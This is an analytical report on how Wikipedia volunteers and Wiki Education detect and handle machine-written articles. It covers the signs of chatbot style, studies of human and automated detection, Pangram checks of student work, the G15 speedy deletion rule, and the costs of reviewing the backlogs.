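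The edit summary, the short note in which an editor explains a change, has become particularly useful for spotting AI writing. Experienced editors write things like "ce", for copy edit. A chatbot's summary is longer and may mention what the edit left alone, probably because the user told the chatbot to keep those things. One from July 2026 includes the phrase "while preserving the original meaning and technical details". A chatbot's summary also suggests that the article itself is machine-written, since few people would write a whole article themselves and then ask a chatbot for a one-line summary.

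### How the signs have changed

A table in the guide groups overused words by period, because each generation of LLMs has its own. It also includes other writing habits that the volunteers date to roughly the same periods.

| Period and typical LLM | Words that recur together | Other habits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024, GPT-4 | 19, including "delve", "tapestry" and "testament" | Telling readers what is "important to note" |
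| Mid-2024 to mid-2025, GPT-4o | 12, including "fostering" and "vibrant" | Remarking that details are not widely documented |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026, GPT-5 | 4: "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting", "showcasing" | Stressing which media have covered the subject |
| Since mid-2026, GPT-6 | 13, including "practical", "steady" and "quietly" | Cautions on how to treat a source; shorter sentences |

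As the stock phrases of 2023 and 2024 became rarer, reviewers had to look more at how an article made the case for its subject. Chatbots tend to list news coverage in the article itself to show that the subject is notable. In August 2025, for example, someone added a claim to the article on an Adelaide pancake restaurant that ABC News had mentioned the restaurant in coverage of nearby incidents, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". The reference given for this claim did not exist.

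In October 2026, WikiProject AI Cleanup listed the most common signs in new text, apart from the unambiguous ones, as Markdown, chatbot-style edit summaries, emphasis on media coverage, vague statements of connection, and disclaimers about sources. An example of a vague connection is a July 2026 draft that says the musician Hans Vermeersch "became associated with musical education" in a town where he taught the violin. An example of a disclaimer is an August 2026 edit that says claims of a miraculous suspension "should be treated as religious tradition rather than as an archaeological explanation". A careful person could have written either. The disclaimers are still useful because the volunteers had hardly ever seen them in machine-written text before July 2026, so a disclaimer in an older edit is a reason to doubt that a chatbot was involved.

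The guide's advice goes out of date quickly. The version that The Decoder described in 2025 included "moreover", "furthermore" and closing summaries among the signs. The current version lists closing summaries as historical indicators and isolated transition words as signs that don't work. A patroller who still relied on the 2025 version would suspect people who write in an essay style and miss much of what chatbots now produce. Contributors can also read the guide to learn what to avoid, so they, as well as new LLMs, may be making the older signs rarer.

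The old word lists are still useful for finding machine-written text that has been on Wikipedia for years. WikiProject AI Cleanup has a separate guide to finding and fixing such text. In early 2026, the guide recommended searching for several words from the same period and then checking when someone added the passage. Searches turn up text from before 2023 "startlingly often", and that text was almost certainly written by humans.

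### Telling hoaxes from real articles

Before ChatGPT, reviewers faced a related problem with hoaxes, which people wrote to look like ordinary articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, tested how well readers could recognise them. They took 64 "successful" hoaxes, meaning ones that went undetected for at least a month, according to *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023). For comparison, they chose 64 real articles created on the same days, with very similar lengths, numbers of links and amounts of formatting.

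The researchers combined these into 320 pairs and showed each pair to ten paid online workers. The workers had to identify the hoax from the text alone, without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs had an obvious answer to catch workers clicking at random, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low score.

Length and formatting misled people. They tended to suspect whichever article was shorter or had fewer links to other Wikipedia pages and, to a lesser extent, whichever had less wiki formatting. The median length of the third of hoaxes that fooled people most often was about 2.7 times that of the third that fooled them least. The article on DXMM, a real Philippine radio station, was short, clumsily phrased and had no links, and people judged it correctly only 31% of the time.

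A classifier got 86% of the same pairs right. It used information the workers did not have, including how long the author had held an account, how many edits they had made, and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before. About 25% of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3% of legitimate articles. When Kumar and colleagues restricted the classifier to length, links and formatting, it got 47% right, no better than chance. They expected this because they had matched the articles on those features, but it shows that the classifier's advantage came from information from outside the article.

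*Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of 311 hoaxes, points to the same difficulty, because hoaxers often follow Wikipedia's style guidelines. It also reports that edit histories identify hoaxes better than the articles' content does.

### Frequent ChatGPT users as detectors

Some people are much better than others at recognising LLM prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to label articles as human- or machine-written and explain each decision. The full test had 300 articles, in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and for each of these an LLM wrote a counterpart with the same title and a similar length. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. In two of the batches, the researchers tried to disguise the machine-written text.

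Everyone read the first batch, which used GPT-4o. The four people who never used LLMs for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones, yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. The five who often used LLMs for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written articles. Only those five read the other batches. Their majority opinion was wrong on one article out of 300, though the researchers had given them no training or feedback.

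The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also looked at grammar, originality and whether quotations sounded like real speech. They knew which words LLMs overuse, while the non-experts suspected any fancy word. The non-experts also treated a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing, which would work badly on Wikipedia, where every article is supposed to have a neutral tone.

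Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One did well on the first three batches, but then mistook the slang and contractions in o1-pro's articles for signs of a human author. That expert caught only 17% of those articles, and none when the researchers had disguised them. Another, who focused on vocabulary and had no experience with Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. The group did well because its members looked for different things. Only one noticed that about two thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles featured someone called Emily or Sarah.

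The trained detectors failed similarly when a new LLM wrote differently. The three LLMs date from 2024, and the word lists have changed twice since then, so the experts' scores may not hold for the LLMs of late 2026. The experts may also score lower on Wikipedia articles, which have few quotations and little room for originality.

Russell and colleagues paid experts $2 per article, which came to $15 to $30 an hour, so each reading took four to eight minutes, including the explanation. At that rate, a panel of five would also take 20 to 40 minutes of volunteer time per article before anyone opened a source.

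### Why the two experiments differ

The most important difference is what the readers had to judge. Kumar and colleagues asked them whether an article was true, and the hoaxers had made theirs look like true articles. Russell and colleagues asked whether a person or an LLM wrote the article, and LLMs have writing habits that an experienced reader can learn to recognise. Factual accuracy was not a significant cue for the experts, so they might well have done no better than the online workers at spotting a well-made human hoax. They could also have correctly labelled a machine-written article without knowing whether any of it was true.

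Experience also explains some of the gap. The non-experts in 2025 were right only about 52% of the time, compared with 66% for the workers in 2016, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison. The researchers also chose their experts partly by results. After one frequent LLM user did almost perfectly on the first batch, they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skilled readers exist, but weak evidence of how common they are among Wikipedia's patrollers.

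### Trust and false accusations

Reviewers have never had time to check every source, so they also decide how far to trust each contributor. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer and a longtime Wikipedia editor, argues that this decision has become much harder. In a panel discussion that Wiki Education summarised in October 2026, he said that editors used to judge contributors by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject. Contributors can now use a chatbot to meet both tests, even if they don't know the subject.

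The hoax experiment partly supports him, because it shows that polished articles could already fool people in 2016, when they still took hours to write. Polish was therefore never a very reliable cue. The experiment also suggests that reviewers should look more at an account's history, which is harder to fake than prose. However, someone who uses a chatbot to make dozens of trivial edits will look experienced to a reviewer who only counts edits.

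WikiProject AI Cleanup advises against distrusting fluent writing, the obvious response to Ross's problem. False accusations can drive away new editors and make everyone more suspicious of each other. The guide lists perfect grammar, formal prose and "robotic" writing among the signs that don't work. Missing citations don't work either, since more than 570,000 articles have tags asking for them and most of those articles are older than LLMs. Curly quotation marks are common in ChatGPT's output, but Microsoft Word and Apple's devices also insert them automatically. People are also picking up chatbots' vocabulary, which makes innocent writers look more suspicious over time.

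WikiProject AI Cleanup warns in its guide to finding such text that even expert users of LLMs should expect to make mistakes. It says they are right about 90% of the time, so an expert who tags ten pages has "probably falsely accused one editor". The warning is sound, but the share of accusations that are false depends on how many of the pages they read are machine-written. At the experts' rates from the first batch, about one accusation in eight would be false if 20% of the pages were machine-written, and two in five if only 5% were. A patroller who reads pages at random will therefore accuse far more innocent people than one who starts from pages with several strong signs.

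As a safeguard, the volunteers recommend asking the editor about the text. An editor who wrote it should be able to explain their choices, and one who mistyped a link can usually supply the right one. A fluent explanation isn't enough, because accused editors sometimes reply with more chatbot text, often written like a customer service reply. Asking for the source passage that supports a claim works better, because the reviewer can compare the two.

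## Wiki Education's check of student articles

Comparing a text with its sources is slow, so reviewers rarely do it for hundreds of articles at once. Wiki Education, the non-profit where Sage Ross works, did it in the summer of 2025. It supports university instructors in the United States and Canada who assign students to improve or create Wikipedia articles. In autumn 2025, according to *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026), 6,410 students on 343 courses added about 5 million words and created 363 articles. Wiki Education's programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia.

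Wiki Education's records are unusually well suited to testing for machine-written text. The organization knows who its participants are, and its course software, the Dashboard, tracks their edits, so it has a full list of the articles they created. Some of these articles predate ChatGPT, so if a detector flags them as machine-written, the flag is false. Staff can also ask a student or an instructor where a claim came from. But most participants are beginners with an assignment to finish, so the results may not apply to experienced editors or publicists.

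### Reading the sources of 178 articles

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes the check. In the first half of 2025, two staff members who advise participants kept finding bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. To find out whether the text was accurate, Ross first ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, which flagged 178 (5.8%). None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's release, and the share flagged grew each term after it. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

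Few of the 178 flags are likely to be wrong. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes a similar test on reading responses from a university course. Pangram rated all 278 responses from before ChatGPT as human-written.

The staff expected to find many invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any. The others cited real, relevant publications. However, more than two thirds of the flagged articles, at least 119, failed verification because they contained plausible claims that were missing from the cited sources. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

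Some of these claims may have been true anyway, but a reader cannot tell which. According to Wiki Education, Ross said at the panel discussion in September 2026 that current LLMs can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

The quick checks for dead links and invalid ISBNs would at best have caught the dozen articles with invented sources. They would have missed more than a hundred others that failed verification.

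Wiki Education does not say how many hours the review took. Even if only five people had worked on it half-time, they would have spent about 50 working days on it, or more than two hours per article. Cleaning up took additional time. Staff moved recent articles back to the students' sandboxes, which are personal practice pages. If the subject was notable but most of the text failed verification, they cut the article down to a stub, a very short entry. They nominated the worst articles for proposed deletion, but other editors objected to deleting several whose content the staff considered entirely hallucinated. Those editors may have seen fluent text with real references and not read the sources.

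### The missing comparison

The review is good evidence that students' machine-written articles were often badly sourced. It does not show that they were worse than what students write themselves, because Wiki Education does not report checking any of the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. In a discussion that ColinWright (2026) started on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that claims missing from their cited sources had always been a problem on Wikipedia, and asked what the normal rate was.

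The normal rate of unsupported claims seems to be high. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) compared English Wikipedia biographies with the publicly accessible pages they cite. They split each sentence into its smallest separate claims and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the cited page supported each one. In a set of 256 biographies, 26.5% of the claims in the main text had no support in the cited pages. In a later version of the paper, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 30%. The LLM agreed only moderately with human judges, about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

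These percentages count claims, while Wiki Education counted articles, and the difference matters a great deal. If 26.5% of claims lack support and an article contains ten of them, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − (1 − 0.265)¹⁰ ≈ 95%

The real figure is lower, because bad claims tend to cluster in the same articles and a human reader would excuse some faults that the LLM counted. Even so, finding a failure in two thirds of flagged articles does not by itself show that they were worse than ordinary ones.

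Beginners' edits are a closer comparison. In *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a discussion on the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, Phabricator, a researcher describes manually checking 51 claims added in December 2025 by people with fewer than ten edits. The source fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25% and did not support 25%. The remaining sources were not in English, were behind a paywall or did not load. Some of these beginners may have used chatbots, so people writing unaided may do better.

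Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the September panel that when Pangram had flagged a student's work, he could always find "some way in which the text fails the verifiability standard". But among the beginners' claims whose sources the Foundation's researcher could assess, only about 37% had full support. At that rate, all four claims in a text with four citations would have full support only about 2% of the time, so an instructor who looked hard enough would find a problem in almost any beginner's work, flagged or not.

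The share of cited sentences that failed in each article is much better evidence. If about a third of beginners' claims have no support, few of their articles should fail in nearly every cited sentence, yet most of the flagged articles did. So machine-written student articles are probably worse than human-written ones, but nobody can say by how much. The staff also knew that Pangram had flagged every article they were reading, which may have made them stricter. They could have tested this by mixing in 50 unflagged articles from the same terms without telling reviewers which were flagged. At the pace of the original review, that would have taken a little over a week.

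Another commenter on Hacker News suggested that many more articles might be machine-written, and that Pangram had caught only the bad ones. Pangram analyzes the prose, not the sources, so it cannot detect unsupported claims directly. But if a student checks a chatbot's claims and rewrites them, the article may have better citations and Pangram may classify it as human-written. The findings therefore apply best to text that students pasted in with few changes.

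Wiki Education can decide which articles to check first without the comparison, because an article with a two in three chance of failing verification is worth a reviewer's time whether or not a chatbot wrote it.

### Alerts while students are still writing

In autumn 2025, Wiki Education began checking students' work almost as soon as they saved it, including in sandboxes. The Dashboard extracts the prose from each edit, removes the formatting and sends the text to Pangram. If Pangram flags it, the student and the instructor get an automatic message and a staff member gets a ticket. Staff remove flagged text from live articles, unless the student, the instructor or another Wikipedia editor does so first.

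A flag is only a reason to look at the sources. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff ask the student to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the student can do this, the text may go back into the article. This saves reviewers a lot of work, because a student who has read the source should know where the passage is, while a reviewer would have to search for it.

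When a student denies using AI, Wiki Education's *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?* asks instructors to look for each claim in the cited sources. If any claim fails, the student must rewrite the contribution without AI. If every claim holds up, the student may publish the draft and the instructor should report the flag as a false positive. This is fair to students, but it makes the records harder to interpret, because some of those drafts may be machine-written text with sound citations. Counting them as detector errors would make machine-written text look less reliable than it is.

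All students must also take a training module whose main lesson is never to paste a chatbot's output into Wikipedia. Maura Hametz, a history professor at James Madison University, found the alerts helpful in the classroom. She writes in *The Wikipedia Assignment* that because an alert came from outside, she and the student could look into it together, and it felt less like an accusation. In the end-of-term survey, 87% of instructors who had received alerts called them somewhat or very useful.

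At first, Pangram raised some false alarms on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose, so Wiki Education stopped sending alerts for those exercises. Students often said they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant. In Wiki Education's experience, Grammarly's smallest corrections never trigger Pangram, but its more advanced features can produce text that counts as machine-written.

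Other flags correctly identified machine-written text, but the student hadn't added it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, told the September panel that some flags in her classes traced back to machine-written text already in the Wikipedia articles. This can happen when a student copies a section into a sandbox to work on it. Wiki Education advises such students to be very sceptical of the copied text, and to delete it from the live article if they can't easily verify it.

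### Fewer flags in later terms

Wiki Education counted 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025. Of these, 314 (22%) were for live articles, and most of the rest came from early exercises in sandboxes. Of the 6,357 new editors it supported that autumn, 217 (3%) received more than one alert. About 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article. Based on the trend in earlier terms, the organisation had expected about 25% to add machine-written text to articles. It credits its early warnings for the lower figure.

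The warnings probably helped. Many students received them during practice exercises, before adding anything to an article, and some removed their own text after a warning. But the 25% is a projection, and every student got the training and the alerts, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Wiki Education also doesn't report how many students received exactly one alert, which would help show how often a single warning was enough.

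Pangram might also have missed more text than before. For this alone to explain the drop from 25% to 5%, it would have had to catch only one in five machine-written contributions. That is unlikely for text from GPT-5, the main chatbot of the time, since Pangram caught more than 90% of its rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests. A more serious possibility is that some students, knowing that Wiki Education was using a detector, reworded chatbot text or ran it through a "humanizer", a program that makes it harder to detect. Wiki Education says it has no good way of measuring how much Pangram misses.

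The fall lasted beyond the first term. In July 2026, Wiki Education published a graph by Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, who study its students' use of AI. The flagged share of students' work rose from near zero after ChatGPT's release, peaked in spring 2025 and dropped to just above 10%. That figure is higher than the 5% at least partly because it includes work in sandboxes. The programme stayed about the same size, so the lower share doesn't come from a collapse in participation. Wiki Education's *Reflections on Spring 2026* (2026) reports roughly 6,300 students on 344 courses, with 401 new articles.

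The decline among students also seems to have started before the decline across Wikipedia. Lebleu's estimate for all new articles and drafts was about 20% at the end of 2025, and it fell only in early 2026. The two figures measure different things, but the timing somewhat supports the idea that the warnings had an effect.

Wiki Education's check depends on paid staff and on instructors who can speak to their students, and ordinary patrollers have neither. Even with both, Wiki Education had to put off other improvements to its training materials because its staff spent so much time on AI, according to its *2026–27 Annual Plan* (2026).

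### Using chatbots for research

Wiki Education does not want students to avoid AI altogether. In autumn 2025 it asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey each time they used an AI tool for their Wikipedia work. Students reported using one in 102 responses, and called the tool helpful in 87% of these. They mostly used ChatGPT, and found it useful for choosing an article related to their course, spotting missing sections or outdated information, and finding reliable sources or the database that held a particular paper. Some gave it their own draft and the list of requirements and asked what was missing. Others used it to correct grammar or suggest categories for an article.

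None of the students reported using AI to draft text, though one asked a chatbot to make a draft sound more casual and then discarded the result. The rules forbade pasting in AI text, so students who broke them had a reason not to say so, even anonymously. Wiki Education calls the project informal, and its survey asked whether students felt helped but didn't check whether the chatbots' suggestions were right. Still, a poor suggestion does less harm during research than an error does in a finished article. A student who reads an irrelevant paper recommended by a chatbot will notice the problem, whereas readers of a finished article rarely open the sources.

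Wiki Education is now teaching students to do this checking themselves. In a new exercise, each student picks an article to which an earlier participant added text that Pangram flagged, and tries to verify the text's claims in the cited source. Students will also check each other's claims the same way during peer review. Wiki Education could use the exercise to make the missing comparison between flagged and unflagged articles, with very little extra staff time, if it recorded the results and gave some students unflagged articles without telling any of them which kind they had.

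## The speedy deletion rule and the review queues

Volunteer patrollers can't spend a month on 178 articles, as Wiki Education's staff did, so they needed a much quicker method. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that until August 2025, most pages they suspected of coming from a chatbot needed a full deletion discussion, because nobody could be certain that an LLM had written them. That month, English Wikipedia adopted the speedy deletion rule G15, which lets an administrator delete some of these pages immediately.

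### From tag to deletion

As with any speedy deletion, one editor tags the page, and an administrator checks that the signs are there before deciding. According to a Taiwanese news report (林 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*), the page's creator can object by pressing a button on the page and giving reasons on its talk page. If the page is already gone, the creator can write to the administrator or appeal to Deletion review.

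The original rule recognised three signs, and Roth (2025), in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, gives examples of each. The first is text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "I hope that helps!" The second is a reference that doesn't exist, which an editor may notice because the link is dead, the DOI leads nowhere or the ISBN has the wrong check digit. The third is a nonsensical citation, such as a paper about a beetle cited in an article on computer science.

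In August 2025 using an LLM was not in itself a reason to delete a page, so these signs had to show both that an LLM wrote the page and that nobody had checked it. Lebleu, who contributed some of the rule's wording, told 404 Media that if contributors leave in something this obvious, editors can safely assume the contributors reviewed nothing else either. This is convincing for a leftover chatbot reply, which anyone who read the page would have noticed. A wrong DOI is weaker evidence, since careful people also mistype DOIs. By October 2026, as 林 reports, the rule required editors to rule out typing errors and expired links, and a single faulty citation was not enough.

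### Why style and detector scores don't count

Speedy deletion is meant to save time by letting editors skip the discussion of pages that, according to Wikipedia's criteria, have "no practical chance of surviving discussion". If six editors in a deletion discussion each spend 20 minutes on the sources, they take two hours in total to review a page that a chatbot may have produced in seconds. Under G15, the person who tags the page and the administrator might need two minutes each. One reviewer quoted by Roth expected the rule to "save countless hours picking up the junk AI leaves behind".

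Speedy deletion saves time by leaving out people who might notice a mistake. In a deletion discussion, a participant can find a source that the nominator missed. In speedy deletion, two people decide, and only an administrator can restore the page. The signs must therefore be ones that a third person would almost certainly accept. Lebleu said that wording, dashes and bulleted lists are usually not clear enough for this, and under the rule such features "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for deletion.

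WikiProject AI Cleanup also states that a high score from an AI detector is not valid grounds for speedy deletion under G15. Editors can tolerate more detector errors when choosing which pages to check than when deleting pages without discussion.

A narrow rule was also easier to pass. Earlier proposals for broad policies on AI text had failed because editors who disliked such text still disagreed about how to handle it. The volunteers first agreed on smaller rules about AI images, drafts and talk-page comments, and G15 built on those. Lebleu called G15 a "band-aid" that deals with the most obvious cases, and expected many more machine-written pages that it doesn't cover.

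### Changes since 2025

In December 2025, G15 was still titled "LLM-generated pages without human review" and listed the same three signs. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors have since changed it to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical indicators. According to 林, the signs now include unusual markup as well as leftover replies and bad citations. The editor who closed the discussion noted that it left some doubt about how the rule applies to computer code, such as templates and scripts.

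The new title no longer mentions human review. This fits the March 2026 ban, under which contributors could not make most LLM-written article text acceptable just by reading it through. The technical indicators should also help identify text from newer chatbots, which invent fewer references but may still leave their own codes in it.

How often administrators use G15 is less clear. The Wikimedia Foundation's figures on deleted drafts don't separate the grounds for deletion, and they end shortly after the rule began. Even an exact count would be a poor measure of how well G15 works. It could rise if more people posted chatbot pages or if patrollers got better at finding them, and it could fall if contributors learned to remove the chatbot's greeting.

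### When a page goes to discussion instead

Pages without the G15 signs still go to discussion, and Wikipedia's artificial intelligence resources page collects cases where someone suspects an LLM. In April 2026 an editor nominated for deletion an article on a chemical compound, which a draft reviewer had accepted the day before. The nominator wrote that a 1958 paper cited in the article did not cover compounds of that type. A defender replied that the article cited the paper for a different point, and the nominator disputed that too. Another editor then explained that the opening sentence reflected a misunderstanding of how chemists name compounds.

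This exchange took less than an hour, but it needed people who could get hold of the paper and understand it. G15 would not have helped, because the paper was real and its subject was closely related.

Other discussions that month centered on ordinary problems with sources. In one, the creator of an article about a book said they had used Grammarly. An editor checked each source and found, among other things, that one was a reprint of another, that the same person had written two of them, and that authors could buy one of the book's awards. A participant then supported deletion and said that whether an LLM had written the article "honestly isn't even relevant".

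A discussion can also run well past a week. One about the origin of the Nigerian word "oga" began on 19 April, and on 27 April an administrator extended it to get a clearer consensus. By then participants were also arguing about whether the nominator had used a second account to add irrelevant sources to the same article. The next day, another volunteer confirmed that both accounts belonged to one person.

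### The backlog of unreviewed articles

New page patrol had backlogs long before ChatGPT. In early 2017, tens of thousands of articles were waiting for a first check, according to The Signpost (2018). The backlog led to the rule that stops brand-new accounts from publishing articles directly. The Foundation had resisted this restriction, but after a six-month trial its own analysis found no harm to new-editor retention and no significant loss of good articles. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the patrol's coordinators wrote in The Signpost (2022) that the problems persisted and that their software needed upgrades even more urgently than four years earlier.

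Volunteers reduce backlogs through drives, which are organised periods of intensive reviewing. *New pages patrol/Newsletter* (2024) reports that a drive in October 2023 cut the number of unreviewed articles from 11,626 to 7,609. When the next drive began in January 2024, there were 13,650. The backlog had grown by roughly 700 articles a week in the two months between drives, so the gains from October had probably disappeared within six weeks.

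Wikipedia was getting 2,000 new articles a week, according to an issue of its New Pages Patrol newsletter from before 2023, preserved on *User talk:Wugapodes*. If that figure was still about right in late 2023, patrollers were reviewing about 1,300 of those articles a week and leaving the rest unreviewed.

Machine-written articles can explain only part of this shortfall. GPTZero flagged about 5% of new English articles in August 2024, which would be 100 of the 2,000 a week. Even if it missed half of the machine-written articles and their true share was about 9%, there would be only 180 a week. Without them, the backlog would still have grown by about 500 a week. This assumes that machine-written articles take no longer to review than others. If patrollers spent several times as long on each, LLMs could account for much more of the growth, but nobody has published those review times.

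Some articles were still waiting a long time for review in 2026. Wikipedia's list of unreviewed science and technology articles, *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026), had 603 entries on 25 March, including one created the previous September. A similar list for linguistics, *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/Culture/Linguistics* (2026), had 62 entries a month later, including one almost ten months old. Each list covers a single field, so neither shows whether the whole backlog had grown since 2024. An article's age may also include time spent as a draft before it joined the queue.

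### The draft queue before and after ChatGPT

A Foundation staff member with the username Samwalton9-WMF (2025) gathered figures on Articles for Creation because of concern that AI was overloading its reviewers. The figures, in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, include the number of draft pages accepted and deleted each year.

| Year | Accepted | Deleted | Accepted as a share of both |
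|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13,088 | 106,242 | 11.0% |
| 2021 | 12,752 | 131,854 | 8.8% |
| 2022 | 10,408 | 119,702 | 8.0% |
| 2023 | 12,377 | 113,947 | 9.8% |
| 2024 | 12,209 | 104,986 | 10.4% |

Deletions peaked in 2021 and fell every year afterwards. The accepted share was lowest in 2022, almost all of which came before ChatGPT. So the first two years of chatbots had no visible effect on these totals. But the totals lag, because administrators delete any draft that nobody has edited for six months, so many of the drafts deleted in 2024 date from 2023.

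The workload rose in 2025, with monthly submissions about 23% above their previous average and reviews up by about 25%. But authors can submit the same draft repeatedly, and the number of different drafts rose by only about 13%. More than a third of the extra submissions therefore seem to come from authors resubmitting drafts more often. Chatbots may encourage this, since they can rewrite a declined draft in seconds, while a reviewer still has to read it again. Submissions started to fall in the second half of the year.

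Reviewers normally accept the draft in about 16% of reviews. As submissions increased in 2025, acceptances and refusals rose by about the same proportion. This surprised Samwalton9-WMF, who had expected the additional submissions to be poor, perhaps machine-written, drafts. If reviewers had turned them all down, the acceptance rate would have fallen to about 13%.

This doesn't show that LLMs had little effect. The figures leave out drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, as often happens to obvious chatbot pages. They also rely on the edit summary that Wikipedia's submission form produces. A chatbot may instead tell its user to paste in the submission code, which adds the draft to the queue without that summary, so the count may miss a larger share of machine-written drafts than of others. Reviewers may also have accepted well-written LLM drafts, as one did with the article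 on the chemical compound.

More drafts also don't necessarily mean more AI use, or vice versa. Lebleu estimated that 20% of new articles and drafts were machine-written at the end of 2025, while the number of drafts rose by only 13%. The two figures cover different periods and pages, but they suggest that some people used a chatbot for articles they would otherwise have written themselves. If so, LLMs would lengthen the queue only a little but add a lot to the time each draft takes to check. The Foundation's figures can't show this because it counted drafts and reviews, not reviewers' hours.

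### Waiting times and the people who review

The length of the draft queue depends mostly on the drives. Wikipedia's list of pending AfC submissions, *User:SDZeroBot/Pending AfC submissions*, had 2,494 entries in early April 2025 and fewer than 500 in early June, after a drive. Dividing the length of the queue by the number of drafts reviewers handle each day gives a rough average wait. *WikiProject Articles for creation/Submissions* recorded between 157 and 292 submissions a day at the start of June 2024. If reviewers handle 200 a day, the wait is about 12 days with 2,494 drafts in the queue and two or three days with 500.

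Waiting times vary widely around the average because reviewers choose which drafts to read. One draft on the April list had been waiting since 12 March. A hopeless draft takes a minute to decline, so carefully written drafts may wait longest. During the November 2023 drive, the acceptance rate roughly doubled, to 31%. Reviewers told Samwalton9-WMF that people are keener to take on long or complex drafts during a drive, so good drafts that have been sitting in the queue finally get a review.

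It is also unclear how many people do this work. The Foundation's analysis doesn't show whether the additional reviews in 2025 came from new reviewers or from existing ones doing more. Other evidence suggests a small core of reviewers, as in deletion discussions. New page patrol had one de facto coordinator for many years, who retired from the role in March 2017, and The Signpost describes a "long void" before two people took over in 2022. In the October 2023 drive, the top patroller scored more than 2,300 points in a month when the article backlog fell by about 4,000, though points probably don't correspond exactly to articles because the drive also covered redirects. If a few such people lose interest, the queue grows even if submissions don't increase.

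LLMs also create work outside the two queues. The Signpost (2025) found a large increase in disputes involving LLMs in August and September 2025, including a significant proportion of the complaints about editors' conduct. In one case, an editor complained of harassment after being repeatedly accused of using an LLM. The accusations were true, but most participants objected mainly to the editor's denials, because using an LLM broke no rule at the time. By March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, "more and more administrative reports centered on LLM-related issues". Neither outlet gives a count, but these disputes are better evidence of AI's effect than the length of the queues, because each one is explicitly about an LLM.

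Volunteers can shrink a large backlog if new cases arrive slowly enough. Fifteen years ago, more than 314,000 articles had a tag saying they cited no sources, and by early 2026 about 39,000 did, according to The Signpost (2026). That is an average net reduction of about 50 articles a day.

### What different checks cost and miss

Reviewers can't check every draft fully. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 machine-written drafts arrive each day, each with 30 citations, and a reviewer needs five minutes per citation. Checking every citation would take 250 hours of work each day.

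30 × 5 minutes = 2.5 hours per draft

100 × 2.5 hours = 250 hours per day

If each volunteer gave two hours a day, this would take 125 people. The total is about five times the 48 hours a day that Halfaker and Geiger calculated for reviewing suspicious edits in all language editions together. Real drafts often have fewer than 30 citations, but reviewers don't know in advance which drafts are machine-written, so they would have to check human-written ones too.

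A cheaper option is to check three citations chosen at random. If *k* of the 30 are bad, the chance that all three look fine is:

(30 − *k*)(29 − *k*)(28 − *k*) / (30 × 29 × 28)

If one citation is bad, the reviewer misses it 90% of the time. If ten are bad, the chance of missing them all is 28%, and if 27 are bad, it is about 1 in 4,000.

The cheapest option is to glance at the page for the G15 signs, which might take a minute.

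| Check | Time per draft | Time for 100 drafts | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 citations | 2.5 hours | 250 hours | Claims with no citation, and reviewers' own mistakes |
| Three random citations | 15 minutes | 25 hours | 28% of drafts with ten bad citations, 90% of those with one |
| Glance for G15 signs | 1 minute | Under 2 hours | Any draft with real, relevant sources and no chatbot leftovers |

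If the 100 drafts resembled Wiki Education's flagged articles, about seven at most would have the citation signs. A few more would contain leftover chatbot replies, but Lebleu was right that the rule doesn't cover most of the problem.

The sample of three works much better on such text, because in most of Wiki Education's flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. But many beginners' drafts also contain bad citations, so a reviewer who declined every draft with even one failure would decline most of those too. Declining only when at least two of the three fail would catch 98% of drafts with 27 bad citations and about a quarter of drafts with ten. It would take a tenth of the work of the full check, but would let through most drafts with only a few serious errors.

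The worst drafts also take less than 2.5 hours to check, because a reviewer can decline a draft once its first two or three citations all fail. Only a draft whose citations keep proving correct needs the full 2.5 hours, which gives reviewers another reason to leave good drafts for later.

Volunteers have also found a way to avoid checking some pages individually. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content sets out the procedure.

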